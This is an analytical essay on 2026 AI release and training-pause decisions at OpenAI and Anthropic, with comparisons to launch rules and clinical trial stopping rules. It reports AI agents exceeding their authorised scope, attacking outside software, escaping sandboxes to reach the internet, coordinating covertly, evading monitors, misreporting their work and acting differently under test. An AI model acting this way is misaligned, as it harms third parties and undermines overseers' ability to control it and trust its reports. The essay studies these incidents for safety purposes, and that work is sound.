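AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of an exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking contests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the computers and people that Astra dealt with, so it could not reach any real ones. The instructions listed the networks that Astra could attack, which did not include the internet.

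In 29% of runs, Astra went outside the contest and tried to put malicious code into someone else's software. Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended before the model had finished what it was attempting, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

AISI then looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing. After it added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither older model ever did. It always received the same automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

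OpenAI knew of the problem when it released Astra. The system card included results from an early version of AISI's test, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. After making the simulation more realistic, AISI published the higher figure on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

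### Why the two sets of tests disagreed

OpenAI and AISI ranked Sol and Astra in opposite order. In OpenAI's test with the planted target, Sol attacked more than half the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked almost five times as often as Sol. Safeguards cannot explain the difference, because both organisations had turned off the systems that normally block hacking.

The results may differ partly because some tests stated the limits more clearly than others. In two of OpenAI's tests, the model had just received an explicit warning or refusal. Under AISI's standard instructions, Astra had to infer that the internet was forbidden, and its attacks became much rarer once a sentence made that plain. But Astra also left OpenAI's planted target alone, even though nothing explicitly prohibited it from touching that target.

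*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI trained away particular faults without fixing their cause. Astra improved most on tests resembling the break-in at Hugging Face, such as the planted-target test, and less in realistic work settings. The post argues that this pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

The post overstates a real pattern by treating minor misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks as almost equally common in the two models. In the system card, OpenAI reports minor flags on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI also states that it built no training exercises to match the planted-target test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training. The pattern could also arise in a model that had improved in general, since it might still do better where the forbidden act was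 obvious than in ordinary office work, where it is often unclear what a user would mind.

Astra's ability may also have raised its score in AISI's test. These attacks take many steps, and the models sometimes got stuck partway, so a more capable and persistent model will complete more attacks even if it is no more inclined to start them. This should do little to reassure someone deciding on a release, because a completed attack harms its victim either way.

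The hardest explanation to test is that Astra recognised that the simulations were not real. It often discussed whether its surroundings were real, apparently more often than the older models did, and sometimes justified an attack by saying they were not. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, AISI's findings would be much less alarming. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour worrying. Astra attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. In one case it miscounted the characters in a string of code and concluded that the string was fake.

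The same doubt applies to the tests that favoured release, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo, which had three days to test a nearly finished Astra, found that it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, Astra also mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anyone who dismisses AISI's results because Astra may have recognised the simulation would also have to discount many of OpenAI's results.

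*GPT-6 Astra*, another review of the system card, objects more broadly to using flag counts from everyday tasks as evidence for general claims about a model's alignment. OpenAI accepted part of this point on September 9, when it added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may respect limits better than Sol in most of the situations OpenAI tried and worse in the one AISI tried. A good average does not cancel a known failure in a particular situation.

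AISI's evidence casts doubt on OpenAI's reason for releasing Astra. OpenAI had found that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It decided to release Astra anyway because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

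A reasonable reply is that Astra evaded the monitors mostly in tests that pushed it to do so, and that OpenAI's monitor also checks what the model does. OpenAI found that highly destructive acts would usually be visible from the model's actions alone. An attack on somebody else's software involves many visible actions, so the monitor would have a good chance of detecting it. Quieter misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, would be much harder to catch.

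### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

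The model had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model stops before the work is finished. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) quotes Jain telling reporters that the company had to find the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. The improvement and the fault may have had the same cause. A model that gives up at the first obstacle will seldom exceed its authority, but training it to persist may also teach it to override limits.

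The timing was commercially bad for OpenAI. Anthropic launched a new model the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI gave up less than it would have by cancelling GPT-6 Astra in September. It already had a leading model on sale and planned to keep the underlying model for further training. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI would investigate what had caused the decline.

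OpenAI also had reasons to be seen as careful. A week earlier, one of its research models had got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Even if the stated reason was true, the same test results might have led to a different decision without these pressures.

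Outsiders also cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 fell slightly or far below the bar, because Jain's published remarks give the direction of the change but not its size.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as a step toward stronger safeguards. It adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet.

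The new model did better work at a lower price, but it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" risk rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It also had the same Critical rating for hacking as GPT-6 Astra. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

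These measures only partly address the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. A filter on dangerous requests does not stop a model from exceeding its authority during a harmless one. Monitoring can catch this behaviour as it happens, but OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of defence that cannot replace good alignment. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often GPT-6.2, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 overstep and misreport on the same tests. Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity reports one, and their accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI had corrected the model's behaviour or mainly added better safeguards.

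Two weeks later AISI published a new test of hacking ability, which used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

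AISI attached many caveats, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The result still matters for later release decisions. If criminals had gotten past the safeguards, they would have gained more from GPT-6.2 than from any earlier OpenAI model AISI had tested on this network, and for less money. A refusal rate that was high enough for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be too low for its successors.

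### Which evidence stopped a release

| Model | Main evidence against release | Who found it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Unease that nobody had measured | OpenAI's testers | Released, then withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4 | Frequent deception by an early version | Apollo | Released after further training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Advanced hacking ability | Anthropic | Restricted to selected partners |
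| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability and weaker monitoring | OpenAI | Delayed, then released with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks outside the permitted scope in simulations | AISI | Released, and kept on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More overstepping and misreporting than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical hacking ability and a High rating for self-improvement | OpenAI | Released with more monitoring |

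OpenAI cancelled one release after its own tests showed that the model had become worse, but went ahead with a GPT-4o release when testers could only say that something felt wrong. The testers were right about GPT-4o, and the measured results were misleading. Measured results are easier to defend in a meeting, as Roger Boisjoly found when he could not put a number on the danger from cold O-rings, but they are not always better evidence.

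Dangerous capabilities had less consistent effects. They kept Mythos Preview from public release but only delayed GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough.

In both OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the new model exceeded its authority more often than the one before. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of its results but kept GPT-6 Astra on sale after AISI published the 29% figure. It had some good reasons to treat the two cases differently. AISI had tested one unusual situation with the safeguards off, and many of OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on also does more harm than cancelling one they have never used. Still, if OpenAI trusts its own simulations more than AISI's, it should be able to explain what makes them more realistic.

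Six decisions by two companies are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. If a company quietly dropped a model after a bad test, the public would probably never hear of it. The releases that were stopped were also the easiest to stop, because Anthropic could still give Mythos Preview to its partners and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's three later decisions allow a partial check on what it promised after the GPT-4o update. It cancelled GPT-6.1 for deception and overstepping, which kept its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It had also promised to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the metrics looked good, but none of the three decisions tested that promise.

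## Decisions to pause or continue training

Cancelling a release keeps a model away from customers, but the model can still do harm while the company trains and tests it. In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice stopped much of its training for this reason. Anthropic also had incidents, but concluded in August that it did not need to stop training.

### How a pause differs from withholding a product

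If beetles are escaping through a hole in the greenhouse roof, the ministry has to stop breeding them until somebody mends it, because postponing their release does not help.

Continued training can also make a model more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model that earns rewards by cheating learns to cheat more. OpenAI found signs of this when it investigated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to that model. As the run went on, the agents (copies of the model that work on tasks with tools) searched increasingly often for hidden files and test code and sent each other more unauthorised messages.

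Misbehaviour during training is fairly weak evidence about how the released model will behave, because more training may remove the fault, as Anthropic thought had happened with Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's warning. It is much stronger evidence about how dangerous the training run is, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage however the finished model behaves.

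A pause can be limited to part of the work, and staff can usually restart what they stopped. A short pause therefore harms the business much less than cancelling a model, so a much smaller danger can justify it.

A partial pause only works if the company knows which work is dangerous. If ten of a laboratory's hundred experiments create 90% of the danger, stopping those ten removes most of it, while stopping any other ten removes only about 1%. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and the models its own staff used, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test that was not monitored in this way.

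Stopping all work on a model also holds up safety researchers, who need it for their experiments. When OpenAI began moving Astra work to more secure systems in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone and offline during a test of hacking ability in July 2026. But the agents got onto the internet, shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers.

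The first warning signs came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after a security alert. The next day, it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face.

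Resuming the tests in early July was a go decision, but nobody seems to have treated it as one. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, which was an instance of structural secrecy. They thought the service was faulty, so repairing it was a good reason to carry on. Someone who knew that the agents had been sharing ways around the restrictions would have expected them to look for another.

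OpenAI now accepts, in hindsight, that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. Staff may have seen many other oddities that spring that turned out to be harmless. Still, pausing one test for a few days would have done very little harm, so even a weak warning justified it.

OpenAI could also have reduced the danger without a pause. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no known solution. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents kept trying when they could not solve a task, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for help or stop when a task seems impossible.

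OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A test of the monitoring in September was fairer.

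### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's first response was to stop its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so well on new tests that OpenAI could not rule out that its hacking ability was "Critical". OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

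On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the pause in reinforcement learning, which had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. These were the main stops and restarts, including those after a second incident in September:

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models running code or using internet tools in research systems | Immediately after the July break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
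| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Late July | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | August 7 | As each piece of work met the rules |
| The run involved in the September incident | September 20 | OpenAI decided not to resume it |
| Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | After the September 20 incident | October 1 |

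According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons.

Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and used smaller runs to see how its models behaved. It also said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This was the right kind of evidence to collect, but OpenAI did not publish beforehand what results would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard or the company had become comfortable with it.

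The evidence behind the August 7 restrictions was different because OpenAI had defined "Critical" long before it tested Astra. If Astra had clearly fallen short of that definition, the framework would have given OpenAI no reason to restrict work on it. No capability threshold covered the other warning, that agents had escaped from a test, so OpenAI had to decide how to respond after the escape had happened.

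### Whether the pause was late or too small

Some critics thought OpenAI should have applied its own rule earlier. On July 25, an expert interviewed for Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) said that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face already met the definition of "Critical". The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the standard.

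One successful attack doesn't prove that a model meets the definition, which requires it to find flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. But OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability, and by that standard the attack was also strong evidence.

The delay probably did little harm, since OpenAI had already paused much of the riskiest work in July. It matters more for how much the public can rely on the rule. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose what to stop and when to restart, but outsiders can hold it to a threshold written in advance.

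Others doubted that the pause was large enough. Axios pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Some OpenAI work on Astra continued throughout the pause, and the company was preparing the model for release.

OpenAI had a reason to pause besides the danger. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom thought that more researchers would have followed without a pause. This does not make the pause less useful, but OpenAI might have been slower to act on the same evidence if its staff had been content.

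The best evidence on whether the first pause was sufficient came on September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

### The escape of September 20

That day, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to find obscure information without using the live internet. When its searches failed, it began looking for gaps in its restrictions. It found one in the system that looks up website addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It sent a test question about France, then 18 more asking for help.

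The monitors worked well. The Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent gets an answer from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues an alert of the highest priority |
| 10:05 | A member of staff acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | The run stops |

OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to prove such an alert false or pause the activity. This alert was true, but the run continued for two and a half hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic switch meant to stop the run failed, so staff had to stop it by hand.

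That report does not explain the delay of two and a half hours. Staff may have thought the automatic switch had already worked. OpenAI had solved the problem of July, when no monitor was watching, but had then found another. The delay mattered little with an agent that was asking a chatbot for help, but an agent attacking a hospital could do a great deal of damage in that time.

OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running and that OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

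OpenAI stopped so much work over 19 questions to a chatbot because the incident showed that its safety case included a false assumption. A safety case is a written argument that an activity is safe, together with the assumptions behind it. This one assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model was able to reach the internet. Other runs might have relied on the same controls, so OpenAI no longer had a good argument that they were safe either.

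This response was much better than the one in early July, when the company repaired one fault and let the tests resume within days. Writing assumptions down also helped, because the safety case already described a finding that would undermine it, so nobody had to prove that the next escape would be harmful.

OpenAI also decided not to resume the run. According to India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the reward signal had correctly penalised what the agent did, so more training might have removed the fault. OpenAI instead planned a new run with more alignment training, which suggests that it did not want to rely on continued training to fix the problem.

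In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concludes that the security measures OpenAI took after the July attack were insufficient. That seems right, because OpenAI had tried to break its own defences before restarting in August and had missed this gap. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

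In *What Also Happened* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's conduct before the July attack highly negligent, but thinks the company has since responded much faster and more responsibly. He still faults it for disclosing incidents slowly and on Friday afternoons, when few people would notice.

### The October restart

OpenAI had set two conditions for ending the September pause: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test its defences further. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. It published its reasons on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026).

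OpenAI had moved training and testing into environments with no internet access and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

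Each weakness that OpenAI fixed made its systems safer, but finding several suggests that there are more. Two teams can estimate how many by searching separately and comparing what they find. Suppose each team finds ten weaknesses. If nine are the same, there are probably only about 11 in total (10 × 10 / 9), and the teams have found nearly all of them. If only two are the same, there are probably about 50, and most have not been found. This method assumes that all the weaknesses are about equally hard to find, so its estimate will be too low if some are much harder to find than others.

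METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's systems in 2026. In a trial review, they found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Neither that article nor The Tribune's reports how far these findings overlapped with those of OpenAI's agents.

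OpenAI reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The second kind is acceptable only if staff can stop a run quickly, which they had failed to do in September.

The conditions for restarting were also incomplete. OpenAI had promised to test its defences but had not announced what result would keep the pause in place, so it could fulfil that promise whatever the tests found.

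### Anthropic's case for continuing

Anthropic published its second Risk Report four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause. The company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it rated the risk from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low" because of recent incidents in tests of hacking ability. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

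Anthropic had disclosed three of its own incidents on July 30 and added a fourth in September. All four happened during hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen login details to get into a security company's database |
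| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

There is a good argument that these incidents did not call for a pause in training. The immediate cause was a badly configured test, which proper isolation would have fixed but stopping reinforcement learning would not. Unlike the OpenAI agents in July, each Claude model worked alone, and none tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic also later tested its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, and found that they reliably caught this behaviour.

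The evidence for continuing weakened after August. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, it decided it had trusted those statements too much. Claude Mythos 5 had misread strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the incident and made that evidence clearer, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof.

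In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's reasoning after it has finished. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

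### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff came across a set that the search had left out. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

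The wider search is much more reassuring than the first, but finding four known incidents again is only a modest test of how well it works. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic's published assessment also omits an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, though the company plans to assess that incident later. Anthropic has given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

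It is unclear what evidence would have led Anthropic to pause in August. Models had broken into real systems and its rating had risen by one step, but its decision stayed the same. Neither Axios nor The Next Web mentions a rating at which the company would have stopped. Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the public version entirely left out one of the most informative incidents about the alignment of Anthropic's models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

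The two companies acted more alike than their August statements suggest. According to the Chinese report on OpenAI's pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. Later in the year, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

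A decision to continue also depends on how soon the next model will arrive. If AI speeds up AI research, a company has less time to notice a fault in one model before it trains a more capable one. Anthropic's reports therefore assess the risk of its models automating research, and METR has reviewed those assessments.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research was low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found it inadequately supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR also doubted Anthropic's staff surveys because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

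This review was already partly out of date when it appeared. It covered models up to Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also reported that its clearest tests no longer measured improvements because its models already got nearly everything right.

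METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On November 5, it estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. It saw no significant obstacle to further acceleration.

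Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The gap between that figure and 1.9 supports METR's caution about surveys. Some staff may have exaggerated, but people can also work much faster without speeding up research as much, because experiments still take time to run.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The claim "not yet twice as fast" could still be true, since the estimate of 1.9 is just below two and measures how quickly models improve, which is not quite the same as how quickly researchers work. But METR's conclusion carries weight because it had also read a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

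Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this limitation in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but the public must then rely on one outside organisation's reading of the evidence.

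The acceleration affects how long safety evidence remains useful. Anthropic's August report covered the period to July 15 and described an unreleased model called Model 2. By October, Anthropic had finished training two more models. A company that publishes a risk report every three to six months may therefore train several new models between reports.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, whether the acceleration is observed or expected. After reading the November report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that many people had expected much less acceleration, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times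 for the year.

Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Acting on a forecast is sensible because a company that waits until it has observed a dramatic acceleration may have little time left to prepare for the consequences. But forecasts are easier to revise than observations, so a company that later wanted to avoid the threshold's requirements could lower its forecast for its own models.

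Unlike the decision in August, this one rested on a threshold Anthropic had written down beforehand. But Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and its commitment to delay now depends largely on what its rivals are doing, so meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige the company to stop training.

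## Rules and roles that give a warning force

Anthropic met a threshold it had written down but could still continue training, because its policy didn't require it to stop. A warning has force only if somebody has to act on it or at least answer it. Organisations have tried to ensure this by fixing limits in advance, giving independent officials a say, asking staff to argue against the plan, and letting outsiders make part of the decision.

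### Launch commit criteria

A launch commit criterion is a condition, written long before the countdown, that a rocket must meet to launch. The lightning rules are an example. In March 1987 NASA launched an Atlas-Centaur rocket into thick cloud over Florida. The rocket triggered lightning that upset its guidance computer, and the rocket broke up with a military communications satellite aboard. NASA and the US Air Force then brought in specialists in atmospheric electricity to write stricter rules. One of these generally requires launch teams to wait 30 minutes after any lightning within 10 nautical miles of the launch pad or flight path.

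The weather rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch and specify what will meet it, so the weather officer does not have to prove that lightning will strike the rocket. On May 27, 2020, the rules stopped the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule about 17 minutes before the planned liftoff, although the president had come to Florida to watch. The crew launched three days later.

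Perhaps the rocket would have been safe on May 27. Rules like this cause many false alarms, but each one usually delays a launch by a few days, which is very little compared with losing a crew.

Launch criteria cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. NASA had no criterion for cold booster joints before the Challenger launch. Managers can also waive a rule, as Larry Mulloy did with the constraint on the O-rings. NASA's ban on waivers in the terminal countdown prevents this only in the last few minutes before launch.

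### Stopping rules in clinical trials

In a clinical trial the evidence arrives gradually, and researchers who keep checking it will sometimes be misled by chance. If a treatment does nothing and they test for an effect five times at the usual 5% level, they will wrongly find one about 14% of the time.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). Let z be the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the trial stops at look k if z is larger than

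2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Data collected | z needed to stop | Chance of so large a difference if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The rule requires overwhelming evidence at first, when a few patients can produce a large difference by luck. By the last look, it is only slightly stricter than an ordinary test, which requires a z of 1.96. The chance of a false finding across all five looks is 5%.

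An independent board of doctors and statisticians usually reviews the data at each look. Its members see the results for each group while the trial is running, but the researchers treating the patients do not. In the late 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and some thought it unethical to withhold them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo and stopped giving them in April 1989 on its board's advice. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. That gives a z of about 4, which would be enough to stop at any look in the table except the first, though the trial used its own stopping boundaries.

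A board can also require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In the Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone therapy, which was stopped early, in 2002, the stopping boundaries allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. This difference makes sense if harming patients is worse than missing a benefit.

Such boards normally only advise, and the trial's sponsor decides. But a sponsor that ignored its board would have to justify itself to regulators and ethics committees, with the rule already written down.

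### Why AI tests rarely allow so exact a rule

Researchers running a clinical trial can count deaths, the harm they are trying to prevent. An AI developer cannot wait for a new model to cause several catastrophes before stopping, so it has to measure something else, such as how good a plan for a biological weapon people can write with the model's help. Patients in a trial also resemble later patients fairly well. Tests of an AI model may represent its later use less well, because attackers will look for whatever the testers missed and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

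The samples are often small too. In Anthropic's planning test of Claude Opus 4, the margin of error was so wide that the true result could have been above or below both limits the company had set. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on the risks of the most capable models, so experts would also disagree about where to set the limit.

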